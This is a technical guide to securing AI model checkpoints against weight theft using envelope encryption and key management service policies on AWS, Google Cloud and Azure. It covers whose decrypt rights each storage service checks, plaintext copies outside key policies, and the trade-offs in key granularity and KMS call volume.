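# Controlling access to encrypted model checkpoints through key management service policies

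## Checkpoints, envelope encryption and key management services

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Developers write checkpoints to shared storage throughout a training run so that, if the run crashes, it can continue from the last save. The servers that later answer users' requests also load a checkpoint. A checkpoint is an ordinary set of files, and anyone who can read the storage can copy it.

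Encryption closes that gap only if read access to the storage does not also give access to the key. A developer can therefore keep the key in a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and checks a policy before using one on request. Amazon, Google and Alibaba all sell one. Whoever loads the weights then needs two permissions, one to read the files and another to decrypt them.

### What a checkpoint holds

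Most of a checkpoint is data used to continue training, rather than the model's weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemises a checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters (individual weights), trained with software from the Allen Institute for AI. The checkpoint was 1,863 GiB, where a GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes. Three arrays of 621 GiB each made up almost all of it. One held the weights in 32-bit precision, and the other two held running averages that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps for every parameter. The step counters, random-number state, position in the training data, configuration and list of data files took up about 0.04 GiB in total.

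That works out at 12 bytes per parameter. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 because it includes the 16-bit copy of the weights used for computation, which the Olmo-core software rebuilds after loading. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the 14-byte figure as a ratio, with a full checkpoint taking at least seven times the space of the 16-bit model.

A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimiser state and round the weights to 16 bits. For the 166.7-billion-parameter model, this leaves about 311 GiB, a sixth of the checkpoint. The rest is useful for training the model further, because resuming without the optimiser's averages can cause large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor*.

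A large checkpoint consists of multiple files because training spreads the model over many processors. Each processor saves its own part, called a shard, to remote storage such as Amazon S3, so each shard is encrypted separately.

### Why checkpoints are worth stealing

The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights as the asset to protect because they combine all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into making them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief could do so without restrictions or monitoring. Besides the weights, the thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thought might be inferable from the structure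 of the weights. If a checkpoint includes its configuration, as Olmo-core's does, the thief probably wouldn't have to infer the architecture.

Access to the weights can also expose trade secrets, because it can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind the model (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*).

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels for model weights. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) cites a Financial Times report that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Defences at that level may hold off criminals but could fall short against skilled, government-backed hackers.

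### Which jobs touch a checkpoint

People seldom need to open a checkpoint by hand. Programs do it, each under a machine identity, which is the account or role it uses to make requests. A key policy (the rules attached to a key that say who may use it and how) mostly deals with these identities, so it is important to know which ones open checkpoints.

| Job | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | An earlier checkpoint, if it builds on a previous stage | A new checkpoint at every save |
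| Restarting job | The latest complete checkpoint | New checkpoints once training resumes |
| Evaluation job | The weights in intermediate checkpoints | Test results |
| Conversion job | A whole checkpoint | The same weights in another layout or format |
| Inference server | The finished weights, at each start | Nothing |

Training restarts are frequent and mostly unplanned. Han and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which unexpected failures caused 419 of 466 interruptions over 54 days, or nearly eight such failures a day.

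Evaluation may load checkpoints more often still. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han et al., 2024) reports how often jobs on ByteDance's AI platform had to rearrange a checkpoint's shards to suit a different number of processors. In six months, this happened 1,870 times when pre-training resumed, 13,080 times when a model moved from one training stage to the next, and 19,844 times for evaluation. These counts exclude jobs that loaded a checkpoint in its original layout, so they understate restarts in particular. Even so, they suggest that most identities with a reason to decrypt a checkpoint did not write it.

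Conversion jobs complicate access control because they need permission to read the whole checkpoint and they leave behind a second full copy. If the copy has a looser policy, the strict policy on the original protects very little. ByteDance's engineers used to run separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result, which took about 10 minutes on average before an evaluation and 31 before training could resume. ByteCheckpoint and Olmo-core instead rearrange shards while loading them. The motive in both cases was engineering convenience, but the change also removes an identity that would otherwise need permission to decrypt the checkpoint.

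### Envelope encryption, step by step

Checkpoint shards are too large to send to the KMS for encryption. Google's KMS accepts at most 64 KiB per request, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, so saving the 1,863 GiB checkpoint once would take about 30 million requests. The limit is deliberate, since Google built the service to handle keys. Alibaba Cloud adds that sending the data to a KMS would slow the job down and move sensitive data off the machine.

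Envelope encryption uses two keys so that the checkpoint shard doesn't have to be sent to the KMS. A data key encrypts the shard on the machine that already holds it, and a wrapping key that never leaves the KMS encrypts the data key. Only the data key, typically 32 bytes long, is sent between the machine and the KMS.

To write a shard:

1. The job asks the KMS for a data key and names the wrapping key to use.
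2. The KMS checks that the job may do this, generates a random data key and returns it in two forms, plain and wrapped (that is, encrypted under the wrapping key).
3. The job encrypts the shard with the plain data key.
4. The job erases the plain data key from memory.
5. The job stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted shard.

To read it back:

1. The job fetches the encrypted shard and the wrapped data key from storage.
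2. It sends the wrapped data key to the KMS. This request is the decrypt call.
3. The KMS checks the policy. If the job's identity may not decrypt with that wrapping key, the request fails and the job is left with unreadable bytes.
4. Otherwise the KMS unwraps the data key and returns it in plain form.
5. The job decrypts the shard and erases the data key again.

Providers vary the details. Google recommends that the program generate the data key itself and send it to the KMS only for wrapping.

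Alibaba Cloud's *Use envelope encryption to encrypt and decrypt local data* includes a working program that writes a four-line file: the wrapped data key, a nonce (a value the cipher needs, which can be public), the encrypted content, and a tag for detecting changes. The file contains everything needed to recover the data except the wrapping key.

In symbols, what sits in storage for each shard is a pair:

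C = Enc(data key, shard)

W = Wrap(wrapping key, data key, context)

The context is a set of labels, explained below. Suppose a thief copies both the encrypted shard C and the wrapped data key W. Decrypting C takes the data key, which at 256 bits is too long to guess. Other keys give no clue to it either. For Amazon Web Services (AWS), *GenerateDataKey* specifies that the data key's bytes are random and unrelated to the caller or the wrapping key. The thief could get the data key from W, but only with the wrapping key, which is in the KMS. The thief therefore still needs to make one decrypt call under an identity that the policy allows, for example by stealing an evaluation job's credentials.

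A single call to the KMS is also enough to decrypt a shard, because the KMS controls only the unwrapping of the data key. AWS's *Generate data keys* states that AWS KMS does not store, manage or track data keys, or encrypt anything with them. Once the KMS has returned a plaintext data key, changing the policy cannot revoke it, and the key will decrypt its shard for as long as a copy of C exists. The program that requested the key is responsible for erasing it promptly.

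### Authenticated encryption and the encryption context

An encrypted checkpoint must be protected from tampering as well as disclosure, because an attacker who cannot read a shard may still be able to overwrite it. Loading a bad file can spoil a training run. It can also be a security risk, because PyTorch, a widely used training framework, saves by default in Python's Pickle format, and *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) warns that opening such a file can execute code embedded in it.

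Authenticated encryption detects the simple version of this attack. It uses the key to compute a tag that accompanies the ciphertext, and decryption fails if anyone has since altered the ciphertext. Google Cloud recommends AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode, a standard cipher of this kind. But the tag does not identify the writer, so anyone who can obtain a data key under the same wrapping key can produce a new pair of C and W that passes every check.

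An attacker with write access to storage could also leave the contents alone and swap whole files, putting last month's shard, with its own wrapped key, in the place of today's. Each pair is genuine, so the tag raises no alarm. The encryption context is meant for this. It is a set of labels that the job supplies when it asks for a data key, and the KMS binds them cryptographically to the wrapped key. To unwrap the key, the caller must supply exactly the same labels. A label might be

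TrainingRun = run-0417

A shard from run-0416 then fails to open when a job tries to load it as part of run-0417. This label would not catch an older shard from the same run, but adding the training step or the file's path would. AWS's *Encryption context* suggests the path because, if someone moves or renames the file, the reconstructed label no longer matches and the decrypt call fails.

The labels are not secret and do not strengthen the cipher. Google Cloud's *Additional authenticated data* states this about Google's equivalent. A thief who holds W can usually guess the right label or find it somewhere. Labels help control access because a policy can require them. AWS gives an example of a rule that lets one application's role decrypt only if the request carries that application's label. A similar rule for checkpoints would let an evaluation job decrypt only with the label TrainingRun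 = run-0417. If the job sent that label with a request for another run's key, the policy would allow the request, but unwrapping would fail because the label is wrong for that key. If the job sent the other run's correct label, the policy would deny the request. Together, the two checks confine the job to one run, even if every run shares a wrapping key.

AWS also writes the labels to its logs in plaintext, so an auditor, or anyone else with access to the logs, can see which run a decrypt call concerned. This is a good reason to label runs by number and leave out the names of unannounced models.

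### Server-side and client-side encryption

The steps assigned to "the job" above can be carried out on the client side or by the storage service. In client-side encryption, the training job or whichever program saves the file carries them out, and storage receives only C and W. In server-side encryption, the storage service carries them out after a training job uploads an unencrypted shard over a protected connection. In AWS's version for S3, the storage service then requests a data key from the KMS, encrypts the shard and stores the wrapped key with it as metadata. On a download, the service makes the decrypt call and returns the decrypted shard. It uses the file's storage address as the default encryption context, and the customer can add further labels such as the training run.

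Server-side encryption is much easier to adopt, because programs that save and load checkpoints hardly have to change. Client-side encryption has to be added to all of these programs, and it works poorly with loaders that fetch only the parts of a shard they need. A single authentication tag over a whole shard can't be checked until the whole shard has arrived, so the developer would have to encrypt in smaller pieces. But client-side encryption keeps the plaintext weights and data key out of the storage service. With server-side encryption, both pass through the service's memory, where an attacker inside the service could take them. Both methods expose the plaintext weights to the machine that loads them.

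The two also differ in what someone can download with stolen storage credentials but no permission to decrypt. With client-side encryption, they can download C and W, but these are useless without the decrypt call. With server-side encryption on S3, the download fails because AWS requires permission to decrypt with the key as well as permission to read the file. An identity that can decrypt but cannot read the storage is just as harmless, since it has nothing to send to the KMS unless someone else supplies W.

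Storage permission and the right to decrypt are separate controls, so a developer can give them to different identities and put different people in charge of each. Client-side encryption always keeps them separate because the reader has to make the decrypt call. With server-side encryption, the storage service makes the call, and providers differ in whether the KMS checks the reader's right to decrypt or the service's.

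## Finding out whose right to decrypt is checked

A wrapping key can keep out individual readers only if the KMS checks the reader's own identity, as it does for Amazon S3. For Google Cloud Storage and Azure Storage, the KMS checks an identity that belongs to the storage service, so anyone allowed to download a file gets it decrypted. All three providers offer encryption under a customer-managed key (a wrapping key that the customer creates and controls), so the feature's name doesn't indicate whose right to decrypt is checked.

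You can find out whose right to decrypt is checked by requesting a shard with a machine identity that has permission to read the storage but no rights to the wrapping key. Grzelak (2024), in *S3 Bucket Encryption Doesn't Work The Way You Think It Works*, ran a version of this test on S3. The other results in the table follow from the providers' documentation.

| Arrangement | Identity the KMS checks | What the test identity receives | Name in the KMS log |
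|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 with a customer-managed key | The reader | An error and no file | The reader |
| Google Cloud Storage with a customer-managed key | The storage service's agent | The decrypted shard | The agent |
| Azure Storage with a customer-managed key | The storage account's managed identity | The decrypted shard | The managed identity |
| Client-side encryption | The program that makes the decrypt call | The encrypted shard and its wrapped data key | No entry for the download; the reader, if it then tries to decrypt |

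### Amazon S3 checks the reader

S3 makes the decrypt call, but it makes the call in the reader's name. AWS's *Forward access sessions* gives the example of a role named data-reader that downloads an encrypted file:

1. The role asks S3 for the file. It does not contact the KMS.
2. S3 checks that the role may read the file.
3. S3 sends the KMS a decrypt call that carries the role's identity and permissions.
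4. The KMS checks that the same role may decrypt with the wrapping key. If it may not, the download fails.

In an experiment, Grzelak uploaded a small text file to S3 with the default settings. S3 listed the file as encrypted, but he could download it as readable text. He then uploaded it again, encrypted with his own KMS key, and could still read it without specifying the key because his identity had permission to use it. Finally, he added a key policy rule that denied decryption to everyone. The download then failed with an error that named his role ("attacker") and the permission it lacked.

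Grzelak had half expected to receive the encrypted file, but S3 returned nothing. He concluded that S3's decryption works more like access control than like encryption. This doesn't weaken the protection of a checkpoint, because the test identity gets no ciphertext to keep for later.

The check also protects against mistakes in the storage permissions. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* describes a storage team giving the wrong users access to a bucket (a top-level container for files in S3). Those users still can't read anything in it, because a separate team controls the key and hasn't given them permission to use it. In the accompanying exercise, an application loses access to its data when its role is removed from the key policy, even though the storage permissions stay the same.

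When a read succeeds, the KMS log identifies the reader. AWS gives a sample record of the decrypt call made when someone using a role named Admin downloads a file through S3. The record lists that role as the caller and includes the file's address in the encryption context, but it has "AWS Internal" in place of the caller's network address. S3 Bucket Keys, an option that reduces the number of KMS calls, make these records less specific.

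### Settings that weaken the check on S3

S3 has encrypted every new upload since January 2023, but by default it uses keys that it manages itself, and no customer's key policy applies to them. Under this default, the test identity would receive the decrypted shard, as Grzelak did in his first trial. Knowing that all checkpoints are encrypted is therefore not enough to tell whose right to decrypt is checked.

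Asking for KMS encryption is not enough either. If the program that uploads a shard doesn't name a key and the bucket has no default one, S3 uses an AWS managed key, which AWS creates in the customer's account. The KMS checks the reader against this key's policy, but the policy allows decryption through S3 for every identity in the account that is authorised to use S3. CloudQuery, a software company, reproduces the policy's text, and an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, describes it in the same way. According to AWS's *Change a key policy*, customers can change the policies of customer-managed keys only, so they can't tighten this one.

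The test identity therefore gets the shard if it belongs to the same account and an error if it belongs to another. A developer who tested only from an outside account would reach the wrong conclusion.

A customer-managed key can also allow too much access. The policy in Grzelak's experiment began with a standard statement that lets the account's general permission system control access to the key. Under this policy, any role with a broad permission to use KMS keys can decrypt the checkpoint, even if nobody had checkpoints in mind when they created the role. Naming the permitted roles in the key policy and leaving out the general statement avoids this. Because existing roles may have this access, the test should cover some real identities, such as the ones engineers use every day, as well as a new one with no rights.

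Shards can also be encrypted with the wrong key. An uploader may refer to a key by an alias, a readable nickname, and the KMS looks up the alias in the uploader's own account. AWS warns that the data may then be encrypted with a key that belongs to the uploader instead of the bucket's owner. Whoever runs the uploader's account would then decide who can read the checkpoint. A bucket policy can reject any upload that doesn't specify the right key by its full identifier. Setting a default key for the bucket is weaker, because an uploader can still choose another. Neither measure changes files already in the bucket, so older checkpoints need to be checked separately.

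A key policy that allows decryption only from the training cluster's private network would block legitimate reads through S3. Even when a request reaches S3 through a private network endpoint, S3's follow-up call to the KMS doesn't include the network details that the policy checks. AWS advises adding an exception for calls that its own services make on a user's behalf. The network restriction for S3 downloads then has to go in the storage permissions.

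The other case is replication, in which S3 copies files to another bucket. Because no caller is requesting the files, S3 uses a dedicated role, which needs rights to the key. An attacker who could assume that role could decrypt any files under the key that the role's storage permissions allow it to read. The role is easy to overlook because no training or inference job uses it.

### Google Cloud Storage and Azure Storage check the service

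On Google Cloud, each project (a container for related resources) has a service agent, an account that Cloud Storage uses to encrypt and decrypt. The customer gives this agent the right to use the wrapping key, as described in Google Cloud's *Use customer-managed encryption keys*. Readers then request files as usual, and the agent decrypts them as long as it still has that right and the key is enabled. Google Cloud states that "no additional requester access is required".

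The test identity gets the decrypted shard. The agent makes the request to the KMS, so the KMS log should show the agent's address for every reader. The reader's name would be in Cloud Storage's own log of file reads, which Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* describes as off by default. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes decrypt calls as the same type of event, a data read.

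This makes a mistake in storage permissions much more serious than on S3. If someone accidentally made a bucket of checkpoints public, the agent would presumably decrypt shards for anyone on the internet, because the requester needs no rights to the key. Google's audit logs also don't track reads of public files. On S3, the same mistake would not expose shards encrypted under a customer-managed KMS key to anonymous readers, because AWS requires valid credentials with every request for such a file, and KMS then checks whether they allow decryption.

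Azure has one more layer, a root encryption key for each storage account (the unit in which Azure groups stored data). The customer's key, held in Microsoft's Key Vault service, wraps that root key. According to Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption*, the storage account uses a managed identity (a machine identity that Azure maintains) to ask Key Vault to unwrap the root key. That identity needs permission to look up the customer's key and to wrap and unwrap with it, but the person or program reading a file does not.

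So here too, the test identity receives a readable shard. *How to verify the effective use of Customer Managed Keys*, by stefanpems, reports that Key Vault's audit records, if the customer collects them, identify the caller by the ID of a managed identity or application. For an ordinary download, the caller is the storage account's identity. Because the request concerns the root key for the whole account, the record can't show which shard someone requested.

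According to Microsoft, a user reading data from Azure Storage doesn't need permission to decrypt with the key that protects it. At least one compliance document gets this wrong. Tenable's *CIS Microsoft Azure Foundations v2.1.0 L2.audit*, a file for checking Azure settings against a published security benchmark, recommends a customer-managed key for stored activity logs because a user would then need both read permission on the storage account and permission to decrypt with the key. That would be true on S3, but a developer who relied on it in Azure would expect a second permission check that doesn't exist.

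A common test of the setup can reinforce the error. An engineer disables the key, sees that downloads fail and concludes that the key controls access. It does, but only for everyone at once. Downloads would fail on all three storage services, whether the service checks each reader's right to decrypt or only its own. Telling the two apart requires a download attempt by an identity that has storage access but no key rights.

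### What a customer-managed key still gives on Google Cloud and Azure

The customer can still use the key to cut off every reader. On Google Cloud, they can disable the key or take away the service agent's right to use it. On Azure, disabling the key makes reads and writes fail with a "forbidden" error for all users.

Disabling a key is valuable after credentials are stolen, because it stops further downloads of everything encrypted under that key. The security team can do this without knowing how many identities the attacker has or whether the attacker has changed the storage permissions. The person who disables the key can also be someone with no access to the checkpoints, since the key can be in a different Google Cloud project or under a different Azure administrator.

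The effects differ slightly between the two services:

| After the customer disables the key | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Download or copy a shard | Fails | Fails |
| Save a new shard | Fails if it would use the disabled key | Fails |
| List the names of shards | Works | Works, if the request doesn't ask for metadata |
| Read a shard's metadata | Mostly works | Fails |
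| Delete a shard | Works | Not among the operations that Microsoft lists as failing |

Disabling the key therefore protects the secrecy of a checkpoint, but an intruder who has permission to delete files may still be able to destroy it. The file names also remain visible, which is one more reason to keep the names of unannounced models out of them.

Using the switch stops the thief, but it also stops every evaluation job, restarting job and inference server that needs to load weights from that storage. A training job that is already running keeps its weights in memory but can't save a new checkpoint there, so a crash would lose all progress since the last good save. A team might reasonably hesitate to use the switch on a vague suspicion. The main practical advantage of checking each reader is that the team could instead remove one evaluation job's right to decrypt, which would be an easy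 decision.

An administrator can also cut off access by accident. Azure Storage can pick up new versions of a key automatically, but it checks for them only once a day. Microsoft tells customers to wait 24 hours after rotating a key before disabling the old version. Disabling it sooner could make a whole storage account inaccessible.

How much data one key controls depends on how the storage service assigns keys. In Google Cloud Storage, a bucket can have its own default key, and a single file can have a different one. According to Microsoft, Azure's customer-managed key protects the root key of a storage account, so the simplest way to separate two groups of checkpoints is to put them in separate accounts.

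Moving data to a different key also gets around the switch. On Google Cloud, anyone who can read a shard and write to storage can copy it under another key or Google's default encryption, and disabling the original key doesn't affect the copy. On Azure, an administrator can move a whole storage account from the customer's key to one that Microsoft manages. Google's organisation policies and a built-in Azure policy can require customer-managed keys, which makes both workarounds harder. A developer who wants to depend on the switch should turn on such a policy before an incident, because afterwards nobody will know which copies to look for.

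### Restoring a check on each reader

Client-side encryption lets Google Cloud and Azure check whether the program loading a checkpoint has the right to decrypt it, a check their storage services leave out. Google Cloud notes that an application can use its KMS directly to encrypt data before storing it. Every program that loads a checkpoint must then make the decrypt call under its own machine identity, which the KMS checks. On Azure, the equivalent is to give each loading job's own managed identity the right to unwrap with a key in Key Vault.

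Now the test identity can download the shard, but only as ciphertext. The KMS has no record of the download because nobody has called it. If the identity then sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, the KMS denies the request. An example record of a direct call in AWS's *Decrypt* identifies the caller, a user named Alice, and includes the network address she called from. A download through S3 would have had "AWS Internal" in the address field, so a direct call gives an investigator somewhat more information.

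The storage service will still apply its own encryption underneath. This layer is worth keeping under a customer-managed key, because the developer can then both check each reader's right to decrypt and cut off access for everyone at once. The two layers should use different wrapping keys. Google's service agent needs the right to decrypt with the storage key, so if that key also wrapped the data keys that the client makes, the agent would be allowed to unwrap those too. An attacker who controlled the storage service could then undo both layers.

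Client-side encryption also protects copies of the stored files. If an engineer copies an encrypted shard and its wrapped data key to another bucket, another cloud or a backup tape, a reader still needs the KMS to decrypt the shard. With server-side encryption, the copy has only the protections of its destination, because the storage service decrypts the data before sending it out.

The approach is rare, at least among AWS customers. Grzelak thinks it gives up much of the convenience of a cloud service, and he observes that no AWS security tool and few auditors can detect when someone is using it. A developer therefore can't rely on a standard compliance report to catch a job that has started to save plaintext shards, and needs its own check. For example, a small program with no right to use the key could download a sample of new shards and raise an alarm if any of them opens as a normal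 checkpoint.

S3 and Google Cloud Storage also let customers supply the encryption key with each request, but this method doesn't check whether the caller is entitled to use the key. When Grzelak tried it on S3, the right key opened the file and a wrong one produced an error, with no KMS involved. Anyone with both storage access and a copy of the key could read the shard, and the developer would have to distribute, protect and replace those keys without a key policy or a KMS log.

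### Plaintext copies that no key policy covers

All of these arrangements control how a reader decrypts the stored checkpoint. Once a permitted job has decrypted it, the job can write the weights somewhere else. The key policy doesn't protect that copy, so an attacker will target it if it is easier to reach than the stored checkpoint.

In April 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of a breach at Sisense, a business analytics company. The journalist Brian Krebs reported, from unnamed sources, that the attackers had used access to S3 to copy several terabytes of customer data. Commentators speculated that encryption would have protected the company, but Grzelak pointed out that nobody could tell from the theft whether encryption had been on. An attacker who downloads files with adequate permissions receives them decrypted and can then read them without the key.

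#### Local disk caches

Downloading hundreds of gigabytes takes time, so a program that loads weights may keep the files on the machine's own disk for the next start. If it saves them decrypted, the next start makes no decrypt call, so there is no permission check or log entry. The cached files will still load after the developer removes the job's right to decrypt or disables the key.

Disk encryption protects the data on a disk that someone removes from the machine or throws away. But while the machine is running, the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them, so an intruder on the machine sees plaintext.

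With client-side encryption, it is better to cache the encrypted shard and its wrapped data key. The machine still avoids the long download and has to fetch only the data key at each start, so a job that has lost its right to decrypt can't use the cache. The program has to decrypt the whole shard every time, but this usually takes little time compared with the download.

#### Copies in the memory of other machines

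Failures are frequent enough in large training runs that reloading from remote storage after each one wastes a lot of time, so some training systems save checkpoints in tiers. Each machine first copies its part of the training state from its accelerators, the chips that do the computation, to its ordinary memory. It may then send a second copy to another machine in the cluster. Only some of these checkpoints go on to remote storage. If a machine fails, its replacement fetches the missing part over the cluster's internal network from the machine that holds the second copy.

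Unless the system encrypts these copies itself, such a restart involves neither the storage service nor the KMS. The test identity's access to the copies therefore depends on whether it can log in to the machines, run a program on them or connect to the service that hands out the copies, not on its key rights. The cluster has to protect the copies through a separate network for the training run, authentication between machines, and a scheduler that keeps other people's jobs off those machines.

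Some of this exposure exists anyway, because a machine training a model has to hold its part of the weights in plaintext. Peer copies increase it. If machines back each other up in pairs, each one also holds its partner's data, so a thief who controls one machine from every pair can collect the whole checkpoint. The copies may also outlive the job that made them, because they are meant to survive a crash. If the system doesn't erase them when the run ends, the next user of the machine might find them.

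A system could encrypt each part of a checkpoint before sending it to a peer, and store the wrapped data key with it. The peer would then hold data it can't read, and the replacement machine would need a decrypt call to recover. This brings fast restarts back under the key policy, but also makes them depend on the KMS when hundreds of machines may be calling it at the same time. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the developer trusts the machines in the cluster. If one team controls all of them and they run only one job, the gain is small.

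#### Converted and quantised copies

Most of the converted copies that developers make are smaller than the original and often more useful to a thief. Quantisation shrinks a model well below its 16-bit size by storing the weights at lower precision, which lets it run on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits per weight, the 166.7-billion-parameter model would need about 78 GiB, plus a little for scaling factors. That copy would fit on an ordinary portable drive and be ready to run.

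A new file doesn't inherit the key policy of the checkpoint it came from. If the conversion job writes to an S3 bucket with default settings, S3 encrypts the output under a key it manages, and everyone with read permission can open the file. The developer has to make the job save its output under a wrapping key whose policy is at least as strict as the original's. On S3, a bucket policy can enforce this by denying uploads under any other key, provided the job can't write to other buckets.

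#### Researchers' exports

Researchers sometimes need the weights themselves, for example to examine what a model has learned, and may find it easiest to copy a checkpoint to a personal directory, a shared notebook server or a laptop. The KMS will have logged an authorised decrypt call under S3 or client-side encryption, but it cannot record what the researcher did next.

Revoking a researcher's right to decrypt doesn't delete a copy they have already decrypted. A developer can reduce the number of exports by having researchers run their analysis on machines that already hold the weights and limit outgoing traffic enough to let results out but not a 78 GiB file. If an export is unavoidable, the researcher can re-encrypt it under a separate wrapping key with a short list of readers, so that reading the stored copy at least requires a policy check again.

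## Choosing how many keys to use and how long to cache them

A developer has to decide how many checkpoints each wrapping key protects and how many files each data key encrypts. Using more wrapping keys lets the developer cut off access more precisely. Using more data keys limits how much someone can read with one stolen from a machine's memory, but jobs then have to call the KMS more often.

### One wrapping key per organisation, model or training run

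A thief is much more likely to steal the right to use a wrapping key than the key itself. The table shows what that thief could decrypt if they can also read the storage and the key policy sets no further conditions.

| One wrapping key for each | A stolen right to decrypt exposes | Disabling the key stops | Monthly charge on AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Every checkpoint | All saving and loading of weights | $1 |
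| Model | Every checkpoint of that model | Saving and loading for that model | $1 per model |
| Training run | The checkpoints of that run | Saving and loading for that run | $1 per run |

Cost is not a good reason to share a wrapping key between training runs. AWS charges $1 a month for each key and adds $1 a month for each of its first two rotations, so 200 runs with a key each would cost at most $600 a month. By default, an account can have 100,000 keys in each region. Sharing a key also leaves the number of KMS calls about the same, because a job has to unwrap the same data keys whichever wrapping key protects them.

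The encryption context can offset some disadvantages of a shared key. Labels such as TrainingRun = run-0417 can confine each job to one run, and the developer can cut off a run by denying every request with its label. But every run depends on the same policy, which gets longer with each exception, and one mistake in it could expose them all. AWS (2025) limits a key policy to 32 KB and says that the complexity of the permissions determines how widely customers can share a key. Labels also don't help with deletion, because deleting the shared key would make every run's checkpoints unreadable.

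Giving each run its own key requires more permissions. A fine-tuning job that starts from a pre-trained checkpoint has to decrypt with the earlier run's key and encrypt with its own. Jobs on ByteDance's platform moved a model between training stages thousands of times in six months. That is too many to set permissions for by hand, so the software that launches the jobs would have to do it. A team without such software is probably better off with one key per model, because engineers who keep running into permission errors tend to fix them by granting more access than the job needs.

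AWS recommends at least one key for each level of data sensitivity, and suggests dividing the data further if some of it has an earlier deletion date. This is a good reason to use separate wrapping keys for a model's training checkpoints and its inference weights. Few jobs read the training checkpoints, most of which are useless within weeks, while hundreds of servers may read the inference weights for as long as the model is in service. If both shared a key, destroying the old checkpoints by deleting the key would also take the model offline, and every inference server would have permission to decrypt optimiser state it never needs.

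### One data key per checkpoint or per shard

A thief who gets an unwrapped data key can decrypt every file encrypted with it, which means one shard if each shard has its own key, or the whole checkpoint if all its shards share a key.

The benefit of giving each shard its own data key depends on which machine the key leaks from. Suppose an intruder takes over a training machine that writes 8 of a checkpoint's 2,048 shards. That part of the model is already in the machine's memory, so the data keys for those 8 shards give the intruder little more. A single data key for the whole checkpoint would also let the intruder decrypt the other 2,040 shards, if they can download them. Separate keys help only if the machine has no general permission to decrypt through the KMS, because otherwise the intruder can have the KMS unwrap the other keys.

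An inference server typically loads the whole model, so an intruder on that server can take all the weights from memory, however many data keys encrypted them. Using a separate data key for each file therefore adds KMS calls but very little protection here.

Sharing a data key also complicates saving a checkpoint. Either one machine requests the key and sends it to the others over the cluster's network, or every machine makes its own decrypt call, which doesn't reduce the number of calls and requires permission to decrypt. The machines also have to avoid using the same nonce with the shared key, because reuse can expose parts of the data and let an attacker forge files.

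It therefore makes sense to use one data key per shard for training checkpoints and one per model for inference weights. The job that converts the final checkpoint for inference can make the switch, since it reads every shard and writes new files anyway. Using one data key per model requires client-side encryption, because S3's server-side encryption gives every file its own data key.

### Counting the calls for a trillion-parameter model

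This example uses a model with 10^12 parameters. At 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint takes 14 TB, which the training job splits into 2,048 shards of about 6.8 GB. The job saves a checkpoint every half hour, or 48 times a day. The inference weights take 2 TB at 2 bytes per parameter and are stored in 256 files. Inference servers start 500 times a day.

Saving takes 2,048 × 48 = 98,304 data-key requests a day with one data key per shard. The inference servers make 256 × 500 = 128,000 decrypt calls a day with one data key per file, but only 500 with one data key for the whole model.

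S3's server-side encryption can lead to far more calls. By default, S3 calls the KMS for every request involving a file encrypted under a KMS key. Loaders often split a large file into pieces, called ranges, so that they can download several at once, and each range needs its own request. If each range is 64 MiB, one server needs about 29,800 requests to load 2 TB, so 500 starts a day lead to about 15 million decrypt calls.

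AWS charges $0.03 per 10,000 calls. The prices below are for a 30-day month and ignore the free allowance, which is worth six cents.

| Case | KMS calls a day | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| Saving, one data key per checkpoint | 48 | Less than $0.01 |
| Saving, one data key per shard | 98,304 | $8.85 |
| Server starts, one data key per model | 500 | $0.05 |
| Server starts, one data key per file | 128,000 | $11.52 |
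| Server starts, one S3 call per 64 MiB range | About 15 million | About $1,350 |

Google charges the same rate for most types of key, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing*.

A data key for each shard costs less than $9 a month more than one for each checkpoint, so the price shouldn't influence that choice. Even $1,350 is very little for a company that runs a model of this size. A 6.8 GB shard is too large for a single S3 upload, so the job has to send it in parts. If S3 calls the KMS for each 64 MiB part, saving would take about 10 million calls a day and add roughly $900 a month.

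### When every server starts at once

The number of calls per second is a more serious constraint than the price. AWS's *Request quotas* describes a limit for each account in each region that decrypt calls, data-key requests and similar operations share. Calls that S3 makes on a reader's behalf also count toward this limit. The default is currently 100,000 calls a second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, 20,000 in seven other regions and 10,000 everywhere else. AWS doubled the limits in July 2024 (AWS, 2024), so many older guides give half these figures or less.

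Customers can ask AWS to raise these limits, except the one for custom key stores, which keep the wrapping keys in dedicated hardware or outside AWS. Each custom key store is limited to 1,800 calls a second.

Suppose a faulty software update makes 500 inference servers restart at the same moment. This is the shortest time in which the KMS could answer all their calls:

| Calls needed | At 100,000 a second | At 10,000 a second | At 1,800 a second |
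|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one data key per model) | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |
| 128,000 (one per file) | 1.3 seconds | 13 seconds | 71 seconds |
| 15 million (one call per range) | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2.3 hours |

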